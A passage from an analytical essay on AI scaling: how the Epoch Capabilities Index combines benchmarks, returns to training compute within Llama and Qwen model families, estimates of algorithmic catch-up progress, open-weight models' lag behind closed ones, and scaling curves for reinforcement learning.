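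Zhang and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which replaces a set of correlated scores with a few combined ones, to the six leaderboard benchmarks. Three combined scores captured about 95% of the differences between models. The best reachable score rose clearly with compute for the first of these but stayed almost flat for the other two.

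## The Epoch Capabilities Index and its relation to compute

Zhang and colleagues could combine six benchmarks into a few scores because every model in their leaderboard data had results on all six. This doesn't work over longer periods, because hardly any benchmark is informative about both a 2023 model and a 2026 one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models on one scale even if they have no benchmarks in common. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The scale has no maximum, so if the same increase in compute produces a smaller gain at the top of it, the ceiling of a single benchmark can't fully explain the difference.

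### How the index joins its tests

Ho and colleagues assume that the score of model m on benchmark b depends on three numbers:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big) $$

Here σ is the logistic curve, C the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. Land and Bikel fitted similar curves to single questions, but Ho and colleagues fit whole benchmarks because question-level results are often unavailable. The log-odds of a model's score equal α(C − D), so a model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with difficulties of about 145. Going from 20% to 80% takes a capability gain of about 35 index points on WeirdML (slope 0.08) but only about 13 on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21). ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models close to 145, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

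Nobody knows any of the three numbers in advance, so the fit has to find them all from the scores. This is possible only because some models have taken several tests. Suppose there are two tests, and we define the easy one as having a difficulty of 110 and a slope of 0.2. Four hypothetical models get these scores:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| P | 73% | 7.6% |
| Q | 95% | 18.2% |
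| R | 100% | 50.0% |
| S | 100% | 73.1% |

R and S tie on the easy test, where the score of any model with a capability above about 137 rounds to 100%. The hard test shows that S is better than R, and the scores of P and Q on both tests make it possible to calculate by how much. The easy test has a difficulty of 110 and a slope of 0.2. P's 73% on it is a log-odds of 1, which puts P 1/0.2 = 5 points above the difficulty, at 115. Q's 95% is a log-odds of 3, which puts Q at 125. On the hard test, P and Q have log-odds of −2.5 and −1.5. The 10-point difference in their capability adds one unit of log-odds, so the hard test has a slope of 0.1. Q is therefore 1.5/0.1 = 15 points below the hard test's difficulty, which must be 140. R, with a log-odds of 0 on the hard test, has a capability of 140, and S, with a log-odds of 1, has 150.

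Real scores never agree this exactly, so Ho and colleagues chose the values that minimized the squared errors. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They dropped models with three or fewer scores because those models do little to connect the benchmarks.

The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Adding ten to every capability and difficulty leaves all predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model at 150 is therefore not 15% more capable than one at 130, just as 30°C is not 50% hotter than 20°C.

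The current version of the index draws on 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI corrects two of the distortions that affected MMLU-Pro by rescaling scores so that guessing counts as zero and, where it knows a test's error rate, the best achievable score counts as one. Unknown errors in answer keys still compress the top of the scale. If a model has run at several levels of thinking effort, Epoch AI uses its best score on each test, so a model's index score can rise with no change in training compute.

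A saturated benchmark also measures capability less precisely. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that a score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4 locates a model to within about 0.75 index points, while a score of 95% locates it only to within about 4. The curve relating score to capability is less than a fifth as steep at 95%, so the same noise in the score covers a much wider range of capability. The post assumes constant noise, which probably exaggerates the difference, because scores vary less near the ceiling. Still, the index needs harder tests as models improve in order to measure the best ones well.

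### The straight line against log compute

Ho and colleagues estimated model capability without using compute figures. When they plotted these estimates against the logarithm of training compute, the points lay roughly along a straight line. Taken at face value, this means each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount of capability to strong models as to weak ones.

However, newer models on that chart tend to have both more compute and better methods. To separate the two, Ho and colleagues looked within families of models that Meta had trained with the same methods and data, and fitted

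$$C = k\ln F + b,$$

where F is training compute, k is the return to it, and b is the quality of the methods. They found k = 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1. A line through all models with known compute had a slope of 0.22, compared with an average of 0.168 within the three families. Roughly a quarter of the apparent return to compute may therefore come from better methods.

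These slopes are per natural-log unit of compute, which is a 2.7-fold increase, so a tenfold increase adds 2.3 times as much as a 2.7-fold one. In the paper's original units, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The index puts them 20 points apart, so one original unit is about 24 index points. The three family slopes are therefore about 10, 11 and 7 index points per tenfold increase in compute.

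Each slope is based on only four models. Ho and colleagues could not explain the low slope in the newest family and were suspicious of it. If Meta had trained the small models to imitate the largest one, those models would perform unusually well for their compute and the slope would look lower, but the researchers knew of no evidence that Meta had done this. The slope also affects estimates of how fast methods improve, because if compute contributes less to progress, more of that progress must be attributed to better methods.

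Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods raise b but not k, and so help small and large training runs equally. They acknowledged that methods might also change k, and wrote that they did "not have sufficient data to test this scale-dependence" in detail. If a new method raised k by 10% and made no difference at 10^21 FLOP, it would cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 1.2 at 10^22 FLOP and 2.3 at 10^25. Ho and colleagues also noted that the relationship between capability and log compute might not be linear. Their straight line is therefore compatible with falling returns to compute under any one method, if methods improved enough at the largest scales to offset the fall.

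OpenAI's models give a rough idea of the return nearer the frontier. In data that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026, the original GPT-4 scores 126.2 and GPT-4.5 scores 137.6. If GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute, about the middle of the range of estimates, the gain was 11 points per tenfold increase. That is similar to the older Llama slopes, but it includes two years of better methods, so compute alone must have added less. Reasoning models' scores track training compute even less closely. Ho and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 used about a fifth of the training compute of xAI's Grok 4, yet GPT-5 scores three points higher on the index.

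### Gains within the Llama families

The Llama families are the best place to look for a bend, because Meta published the size of each model and the number of training tokens. Meta trained the smallest LLaMA on 1 trillion tokens and the largest on 1.4 trillion, every Llama 2 model on 2 trillion, and the Llama 3 and 3.1 models on about 15 trillion. The table lists each model's compute, calculated as 6ND, alongside its September index score from Epoch AI.

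| Step | Increase in compute | Gain in index points | Points per tenfold | 90% range, points per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7B to 65B | 13× | 13.8 | 12.3 | 2.5 to 22.5 |
| Llama 2, 7B to 70B | 10× | 15.2 | 15.2 | 5.0 to 25.1 |
| Llama 3, 8B to 70B | 8.8× | 6.2 | 6.6 | 0.2 to 15.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | 8.8× | 10.1 | 10.8 | 2.2 to 22.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B to 405B | 6.0× | 3.5 | 4.5 | −1.5 to 11.7 |

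The last step looks like a sharp fall in returns, and errors in the compute figures can't explain much of it. Epoch AI's compute estimate for Llama 3.1-70B is about a quarter higher than 6ND gives. Using it would change the two Llama 3.1 slopes to 9.7 and 5.1, which narrows the gap but leaves most of it. In the MIT regression, errors in compute looked like the main reason for the low slope among large models. Compute for the Llama 3.1 models is known fairly well, yet the upper slope is still lower.

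The index scores are much less certain than the compute. The ranges in the table come from Epoch AI's 90% intervals for the individual models and assume that the models' errors are independent. The two Llama 3.1 slopes differ by 6.3 points, with a standard error of about 8, so the data are quite compatible with no bend. Models that take the same tests probably share some of their errors, which would make the comparison more precise than this calculation implies. But the scores are visibly noisy. Llama 3.1-8B scores a point lower than its predecessor, Llama 3-8B. The Llama 3 models used nearly the same compute as the Llama 3.1 models of the same sizes, yet the step from 8B to 70B brought only 6.6 points per tenfold increase in compute, which is not much more than the smaller Llama 3.1 slope of 4.5.

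If the bend is real, Meta's heavy training of its small models explains part of it. Llama 3.1-8B was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, the 70B model on about 210 and the 405B model on 39, compared with the roughly 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. By the time the 8B model had seen most of its data, further tokens were adding little, so it scored lower than a larger model could have with the same compute. The improvement from 8B to 70B then looks unusually large for the added compute, because the 8B model had too few parameters for the compute it used.

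Hoffmann's formula for prediction error suggests how large this effect should be. It predicts that loss falls by 0.097 per tenfold increase in compute from 8B to 70B, and by 0.049 from 70B to 405B. If index points followed the absolute fall in loss, the second slope would be half the first, or about 5.5 points per tenfold increase. If they followed the share of the removable loss that each step eliminates, the second slope would be about 7.8. The measured slope of 4.5 is closer to 5.5, but its range easily includes both. The formula's constants also come from older models trained on different text.

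A code-focused family from Alibaba, Qwen2.5-Coder, shows a clearer decline. The September data include six sizes. If Alibaba trained them all on the same amount of text, their compute differs only by their size, and the gains per tenfold are as follows:

| Step | Gain in index points | Points per tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B to 1.5B | 15.1 | 32 |
| 1.5B to 3B | 4.9 | 16 |
| 3B to 7B | 5.5 | 15 |
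| 7B to 14B | 3.3 | 11 |
| 14B to 32B | 3.1 | 9 |

The smallest model's score is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from 63 to 99, so the first slope is only a rough estimate. But the decline continues through the later steps, and it roughly matches the formula, in which the fall in loss per tenfold increase shrinks by two thirds between the first step and the last. The largest of these models scores 119, more than ten points behind the best models of its time, so being at the frontier did not cause the decline. Adding parameters while the data stay fixed brings smaller and smaller gains, even for quite weak models.

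Benchmark ceilings are a less convincing explanation for the Llama 3.1 pattern. If the 405B model had been near the maximum score on most of its tests, its index score would be very uncertain. But its 90% interval is only 6 points wide, compared with 7 for the 70B model and 17 for the 8B model. The interval is narrow partly because the model's score is close to that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Epoch AI fixes at 130. Faulty answer keys could still have hidden part of the gain, as they would on MMLU-Pro.

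Post-training makes the last step harder to interpret. Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released five months after Llama 3.1, scores 127.4. This is two points higher than Llama 3.1-70B, a model of the same size, and the gain is more than half the distance to the 405B model. If Meta tuned one of the two larger Llama 3.1 models better than the other, a difference of this size could create the bend or hide a bigger one. So returns probably do decline somewhat within Llama 3.1. Much of that decline is expected when the amount of data is fixed, and the scores are too noisy to show whether there is another cause.

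### Whether equal steps mean equal gains

This all assumes that a point near 115 is worth the same as a point near 130. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not scale linearly with the index.

The objection is that the scores don't establish this equality. Someone could stretch the upper part of the scale and adjust every benchmark's curve to match. The predicted scores and the order of the models would stay the same, but the distances between models would change. The only reason to prefer the original distances is the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same S-shape, differing only in position and steepness. It isn't obvious why chess puzzles, science questions and software tasks should all share that shape. IQ scores have the same problem, since the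 gap between 85 and 100 equals the gap between 130 and 145 only by convention.

Whether Llama 3.1 shows diminishing returns depends on the scale used to measure ability. One possible scale doubles ability with every five index points, which is about how task length rose with the index when Epoch AI launched it. If the 8B model is at 1 on this scale, the 70B model is at 4.1 and the 405B model is at 6.6. Each step up in model size then adds about 3.3 units per tenfold increase in compute, so returns no longer diminish. A model family that gained a constant number of index points per tenfold increase in compute would show accelerating returns on this scale.

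The straight line against log compute also comes partly from how the index was built. Ho and colleagues chose an S-shaped curve partly because benchmark scores were already known to follow one as compute grows. When scores follow that curve, their log-odds rise in a straight line with log compute. The index converts scores into capability through log-odds, so even one such benchmark would produce a straight line.

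This is only partly circular, because the index has to fit many tests at once. If extra compute improved scores on easy tests but did much less for hard ones, relative to how well those tests separate models in general, the capability estimates would bend at high compute, whatever curve the analyst had chosen. Ho and colleagues saw no obvious bend, which is some evidence against a sharp fall in returns, though improving methods could hide a gradual one.

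They also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. On that line, a rise from 85% to 95% reflects the same gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 60%, whereas on the logistic curve it reflects three times the gain. In ten-fold cross-validation, where each tenth of the scores is predicted from the rest, both curves explained about 87% of the variation in scores, with typical errors of around ten percentage points, so the scores give no reason to prefer the logistic curve. The choice of curve is unlikely to change the broad picture much, though, because the index combines dozens of tests and most of the information comes from the middle of each curve, where the two are similar.

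The best reply to the objection is that the index predicts results it wasn't built from. Ho and colleagues compared it with the length of tasks that models could complete, as measured by the research group METR. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of task length on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. The index explained 85% of the variation. GPQA Diamond alone explained 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. FrontierMath explained 97%, but with only about ten models. The test can't be repeated in the same form with the current index, because Epoch AI now includes METR's results in it.

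This shows that the index measures something real beyond its own tests and that its distances aren't arbitrary, but not that equal distances are equal steps of ability. Because the index rises in a straight line with the logarithm of task length, equal steps on the index correspond to equal ratios of task length, so someone who cares about task length itself would value later points more than earlier ones. When measuring returns to compute, it is therefore safer to compare models that are close together on the index and to check whether a bend also appears on another reasonable scale, which the Llama 3.1 bend does not.

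A single number also hides differences between kinds of ability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, which supports the idea of a common factor. But comparisons between very old and very new models partly inflate this figure, because such models rank the same way on almost any benchmark. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, and worse on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken. Compute used to improve one kind of skill may therefore raise the index by more or less, depending on which tests Epoch AI includes.

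*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, replaces the single number with four abilities and predicts held-out scores considerably better. Some of that improvement comes from including human test-takers, who do well on ARC-AGI and poorly on GPQA, while many models do the opposite. The analysis also found that the older question-answering tests form a separate ability, and that nobody has run the tests that define it most clearly on a frontier model. The estimated gap between an early Llama and a current frontier model therefore depends on a chain of intermediate models and tests, and any error in linking those tests changes the apparent slope of capability against compute over the whole range.

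## How fast cheaper models catch up with the frontier

Models improve through more compute and better methods, so any estimate of the return to compute implies an estimate of how fast methods improve. "Algorithmic progress" can mean two different rates. One is the rate at which better methods improve the best models when training compute stays the same. The other, catch-up progress, is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reproduce a capability that some model already has. The 50-fold fall that Mertens and colleagues reported for a 15% score on MMLU-Pro was catch-up progress.

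If capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, and better methods lift the whole line equally, the two rates describe the same shift. One measures how far the line moves up, and the other how far it moves to the left. Ho and colleagues used this to convert one rate into the other. With the slope of 0.168 from the Llama families, they found that better methods raised frontier capability by 0.297 units a year at fixed compute, which is about seven points on the current Epoch Capabilities Index. In their equation, C = k ln F + b, k is this slope, and a rise of 0.297 in b, the quality of the methods, lets the logarithm of compute fall by 0.297/0.168 without any loss of capability. The required compute therefore falls each year by a factor of

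$$e^{0.297/0.168} = e^{1.77} \approx 6.$$

A flatter slope raises this estimate, both because it leaves more of the yearly improvement for methods to explain and because matching that improvement then takes more compute. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year in the same data. If compute grows by a factor G each year, it contributes k ln G of that rise, and methods contribute the rest. The yearly saving is then

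$$M = \exp\left(\frac{0.55 - k\ln G}{k}\right) = \frac{e^{0.55/k}}{G}.$$

With G = 5, roughly Epoch AI's estimate for frontier language models, this simple formula comes close to the published figures.

| Source of the slope | Slope k | Yearly saving from the formula | Estimate by Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 3× | 4× |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 4× | 5× |
| Average of the three families | 0.168 | 5× | 6× |
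| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 20× |

The three families together are consistent with any rate from 1× to 50× a year. So if returns to compute are lower at the frontier, methods there must have improved faster than 6× a year to produce the observed progress.

### Why followers can move faster than the leader

The two rates differ when a developer catching up has help that the leader didn't have. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether companies can compensate for having a tenth of the frontier's compute.

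Followers catch up partly because they know that something is possible. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, although little about it was public. After OpenAI released o1, several companies produced reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. But the leaders can also copy, especially from rivals who publish their models.

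Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, favours followers more clearly. The stronger model also supplies synthetic data, meaning training text written by a model instead of a person. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller Qwen models, the results depended heavily on the test:

| Model | Active parameters | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
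| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed to reach a given score by several orders of magnitude on MATH, but only several-fold on GPQA. It guesses that distillation reduces compute several-fold across a broad range of abilities, but probably not tenfold. The evidence is limited. One of the better examples is Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, though distillation was only one part of its training.

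Catch-up figures also leave out efficiency gains made before a capability is first reached. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7× a year. It argues that efficiency may often improve faster before a capability appears than afterwards, because older methods might have needed an astronomical amount of compute to reach it. Nobody runs older methods at that scale, so these early gains aren't measured.

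### An estimate of 16× to 60× a year

An analysis posted on the forum LessWrong in late 2025 measured catch-up directly for models released between 2023 and 2025. It combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the Intelligence Index, then an average of ten benchmarks run by the company Artificial Analysis. For each score level, among the models that scored at least that high, it kept each one that used less training compute than all earlier ones. It then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of these models' compute against their release dates to estimate how fast the compute needed to reach that score fell each year.

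| Score reached | Models on the efficiency frontier | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16× |
| 10 | 3 | 70× |
| 15 | 6 | 11× |
| 20 | 8 | 9× |
| 25 | 7 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | 17× |
| 35 | 5 | 26× |
| 40 | 6 | 17× |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | 2× |
| 55 | 2 | 11× |
| 60 | 2 | 6× |

The median fall is 16× a year. The weighted geometric mean is 57×, but the author chose the weights by judgement and set them to zero above level 45. Dropping level 45 as well lowers the mean to about 25×. All six models at that level came out within seven months, so the fit extends a short, steep fall to a whole year. Ho and colleagues give an extreme example of this problem. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 a month after Grok 4's release with about a fifth of the compute, and at that pace compute would fall by a factor of 5^12, or 244 million, in a year.

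Ho and colleagues had tried a similar method. Their results ranged from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×, and they reported these in an appendix because they trusted them less than their main estimate. The LessWrong author found this unconvincing because the main estimate takes its slope from only twelve Llama models. Ho and colleagues' doubts about the method and the LessWrong author's objection to the main estimate are both fair.

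The author's overall estimate was a fall of about 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. This is more cautious than the headline figures, and the interval includes the 6× from the Llama slopes.

One commenter argued that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 drove the result. Their developers had reportedly used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model would look like rapid progress by comparison. When the author excluded both models, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The commenter withdrew the claim, but noted that the fall in the average was large for what was probably the effect of one model, and still thought that such a wide spread of slopes made the method unreliable. The author replied that the spread justified a wide interval but didn't justify keeping the older figure of 3× a year, which covers only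 pretraining. The commenter agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up.

Other objections are harder to settle by rerunning the analysis. Developers may tune later models to the benchmarks, and test questions leak over time, so some of the apparent catch-up may not carry over to other tasks. The author accepted both points. Missing data could also distort the slopes, because there was no good compute estimate for OpenAI's o1, which reached Grok 3's level earlier and possibly with less compute.

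Reasoning models raise a different difficulty because they can take less compute to train but cost more to use. In the author's own check, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B scored higher than Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with an eleventh of the training compute. But it generated about 60 million tokens to complete the index's tests, against 8.5 million for the older model. By the author's rough estimate, running the tests cost $38 instead of $3.40. With the cost of use up 11-fold, a company that runs the model heavily may have saved nothing. This increase is less certain than the reduction in training compute because prices vary widely between providers.

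Prices that include these extra tokens point to slower progress. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found in *The Price of Progress* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by 5× to 10× a year between April 2024 and November 2025. To isolate the effect of better methods, they looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because competition keeps profit margins on these low. After also adjusting for cheaper hardware, they estimated that better methods cut the cost by about 3× a year. The fall was much faster at high scores, at 31× a year in the top band of GPQA Diamond compared with 1.7× in the lowest. These are costs of running models, not training them, so they don't refute the 20× estimate.

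The discussion also produced two forecasts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the Intelligence Index in September 2025, with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The commenter predicted that by 29 September 2026 the lowest-compute model to reach 65 would have used around 3 × 10^23 FLOP (80% interval 6 × 10^22 to 10^24), a 13× reduction. The author, who disagreed with the commenter about method, predicted 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20× reduction.

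Neither forecast can be resolved as written, because the index changes its tests between versions, as Raschka (2026) notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses version 4.1.1 for its ranking of 1 September. A score of 65 on one set of tests is not equivalent to a score of 65 on another. A fair substitute would be to find the model that uses the least compute to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on the original ten tests, but this also requires reliable compute figures for the candidates.

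### Gains that appear only at large scale

The older figure of 3× a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a paper led by Anson Ho that covers pretraining from 2012 to 2023. It estimates that better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of about 22,000 over that period. The paper's main model assumes that a better method saves the same share of compute in small and large training runs. The paper also tested a variant in which the scaling law's exponents could change over time, and found that such changes had contributed very little.

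Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion through experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small modern language model and replaced its newer components with older ones, such as earlier ways of encoding word positions or adjusting the parameters. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and together they reduced it by less than a factor of ten. Because the savings overlapped, multiplying them predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an LSTM, an older type of network, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

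They then trained LSTMs and transformers, the design behind current language models, at a range of sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target for prediction error, and 29 times less to reach a stricter one. Extrapolating this trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount of compute for a notable model in 2023, gives a reduction of about 350-fold. Adding the better split between model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, along with smaller improvements, brings the total to 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers and the better split, whose effects both depend on scale, account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

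This is a long extrapolation, since the largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues warn that the result is sensitive to the LSTM's exponent, and that better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. Still, their account could explain why the 2024 analysis found no such effect. Compute budgets grew about fourfold a year, so a saving that grows with compute is hard to distinguish from one that grows with time.

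The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. Suppose developers invent nothing new and train the same kind of modern transformer with more compute each year. Its efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while its advantage over a slightly simpler transformer stays at a factor of two.

Small developers gain much less from methods of this kind. At 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better methods may have reduced the compute needed by only about 20-fold, while hardware improved roughly 32-fold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another interpretation, that developers found methods that work best at large scale because they were scaling up. If compute had stopped growing, they might have looked for and found methods that help small training runs.

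### Whether low-budget models converge on the frontier

Catch-up progress reduces the cost of old capabilities, but the frontier moves on in the meantime. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that diminishing returns will nevertheless bring cheap models close to the best ones. They compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with one who starts there and spends 3.57 times more each year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4× a year and methods that improve 2.8× a year. The difference in their prediction error after t years is

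$$\Delta L = A\left[(1.4 \times 2.8)^t C_0\right]^{-\alpha} - A\left[(1.4 \times 2.8 \times 3.57)^t C_0\right]^{-\alpha},$$

where C₀ is the initial compute, A = 1070 and α = 0.155. With these constants, the gap is 0.12 after one year and peaks at 0.20 after a little over three. After ten years it is down to 0.09, although the larger developer is by then spending about $336 million. Both models approach the same irreducible loss, and the one with less compute is simply later.

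The conclusion depends on measuring performance by prediction error. On a scale that rises steadily with the logarithm of compute, the gap between the same two developers grows indefinitely. At the slope of 0.168, the developer with the fixed budget would fall about five points further behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index each year.

The same research group has since made this point in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). The paper proves that the gap always closes on a measure with a maximum, such as a benchmark score. On a measure without one, under mild conditions, it closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The paper describes two software engineers who use AI. One checks the code every few hours and wants fewer errors in each stretch. Because the success rate can't exceed 100%, cheap models are eventually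 good enough for this engineer. The other wants the model to work alone for as long as possible, and keeps gaining from bigger models.

Open-weight models offer a partial test, because their developers mostly have less compute than the leading closed companies. Raschka measured each open model's lag as the time since a closed model first reached its score. On 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days for the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 177 days for the best American one, Amazon's Ergo. At release, the lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1-405B in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, and 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. These lags show no clear trend, and they may understate the gap, since companies can reach a score privately before they release a model.

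The measured lag also depends on the choice of test. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) extrapolated a shrinking gap on the Intelligence Index to zero on that date. But the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months, and Dborin didn't take the trend line at face value. Raschka's 93 days, measured on the day of the forecast but with a different index, fits the flat line better. Barry reports a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Mozilla reports a gap of five points on 1 September 2026, against an average of eight. That could indicate convergence, but the gap narrows whenever a strong open model comes out and widens again with the next closed one. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues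 (2026) also warn against using a single set of benchmarks for the whole period, because each benchmark reflects the era when it was created.

A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute has to wait until the compute needed to match the leader's current capability has fallen tenfold, so the rates of catch-up suggest how long the lag should be.

| Yearly fall in compute | Time to make up a tenfold disadvantage |
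|---|---|
| 3× | 25 months |
| 6× | 15 months |
| 20× | 9 months |
| 60× | 7 months |

Lags of three to six months are shorter than all of these. Either catch-up is very fast, or the leading open models use more than a tenth of the compute of the closed models they match. Both are plausible. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 used 4 × 10^24 FLOP and guesses that o1 used 4 × 10^25, which would be a tenfold saving within months. But that saving includes the one-off gain from copying the idea of a reasoning model.

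A steady lag differs from what the convergence argument implies but doesn't refute it, because open-weight developers don't have fixed budgets. Their training compute has grown almost as fast as the frontier's, and Epoch AI thinks this is why they have kept pace. Distillation would also tend to keep them a few months behind, since a developer can't distil a model that doesn't exist yet. New American data centres may provide a more informative test if they widen the difference in compute. If capability keeps rising with the logarithm of compute, open models should then fall further behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, even as the gap on older benchmarks closes.

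## Reinforcement learning and inference compute

Until 2024, developers used nearly all of a language model's training compute for pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 also go through reinforcement learning (RL) after pretraining. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and the training procedure makes successful attempts more likely. The finished model also uses more inference compute for every answer because it reasons at length. A chart with pretraining compute on the horizontal axis leaves out both the RL compute and the inference compute.

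The omission hardly mattered at first. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek spent about 100,000 chip-hours on RL for R1-Zero, an early version of R1, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. But the paper also reports that OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. A chart from xAI suggested that by July 2025 the company had spent as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as on pretraining.

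Leaving out RL makes returns at the top look too high. Suppose a new model has twice the pretraining compute of an old one that had no RL, uses as much compute again for RL, and scores 1.0 log-odds higher. If we count only pretraining, the slope is 3.3 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute. If we also count RL, the new model used four times the compute, and the slope is 1.7. Even 1.7 overstates the return to training if the new model also writes much longer answers, because some of the gain then comes from inference compute. Capability has risen faster since reasoning models appeared, so anyone plotting it against pretraining compute alone would attribute to pretraining a speed-up that had other causes.

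RL is also hard to add to the total, because the model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them. Khatri and colleagues typically used 64 of 80 chips to generate attempts and 16 to update the model. Generation therefore accounts for 80% of the chip-hours, but only about a quarter of the FLOP if the model trains once on everything it generates. This is because generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, while training on it takes about six. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts RL in FLOP, while Khatri and colleagues count chip-hours, so their curves aren't directly comparable.

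### A scaling curve for reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours to find out how performance grows with RL compute. Most runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted 1,000 held-out problems 16 times each, and the researchers fitted this curve to its average pass rate:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

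R₀ is the pass rate before RL, and R_C is the pass rate after an amount C of RL compute. The asymptote A is the pass rate that the model would approach with unlimited RL. The midpoint C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B is the steepness. If f is the share of the possible gain made so far, the formula becomes

$$\ln\frac{f}{1-f} = B\ln\frac{C}{C_{\text{mid}}},$$

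which is the familiar logistic curve in log compute. With B at 1.92, the value for the standard setup, going from 10% to 90% of the possible gain takes about ten times the compute. The curve for a single model is therefore short. The model improves quickly over roughly one order of magnitude of compute and then nearly stops.

| Setup | Midpoint (chip-hours) | Steepness B | Asymptote A |
|---|---|---|---|
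| Standard, 8 billion parameters | 2,542 | 1.92 | 61.0% |
| Longer answers during training | 11,272 | 1.89 | 64.5% |
| Larger batches of problems | 10,909 | 1.70 | 64.5% |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 71.0% |

The smaller model's plateau at 61% is below the test's ceiling, since a larger model reaches 71%. On MMLU-Pro, by contrast, faulty questions could explain why scores levelled off. The plateau here shows that returns to RL run out when the model, training set and method are fixed.

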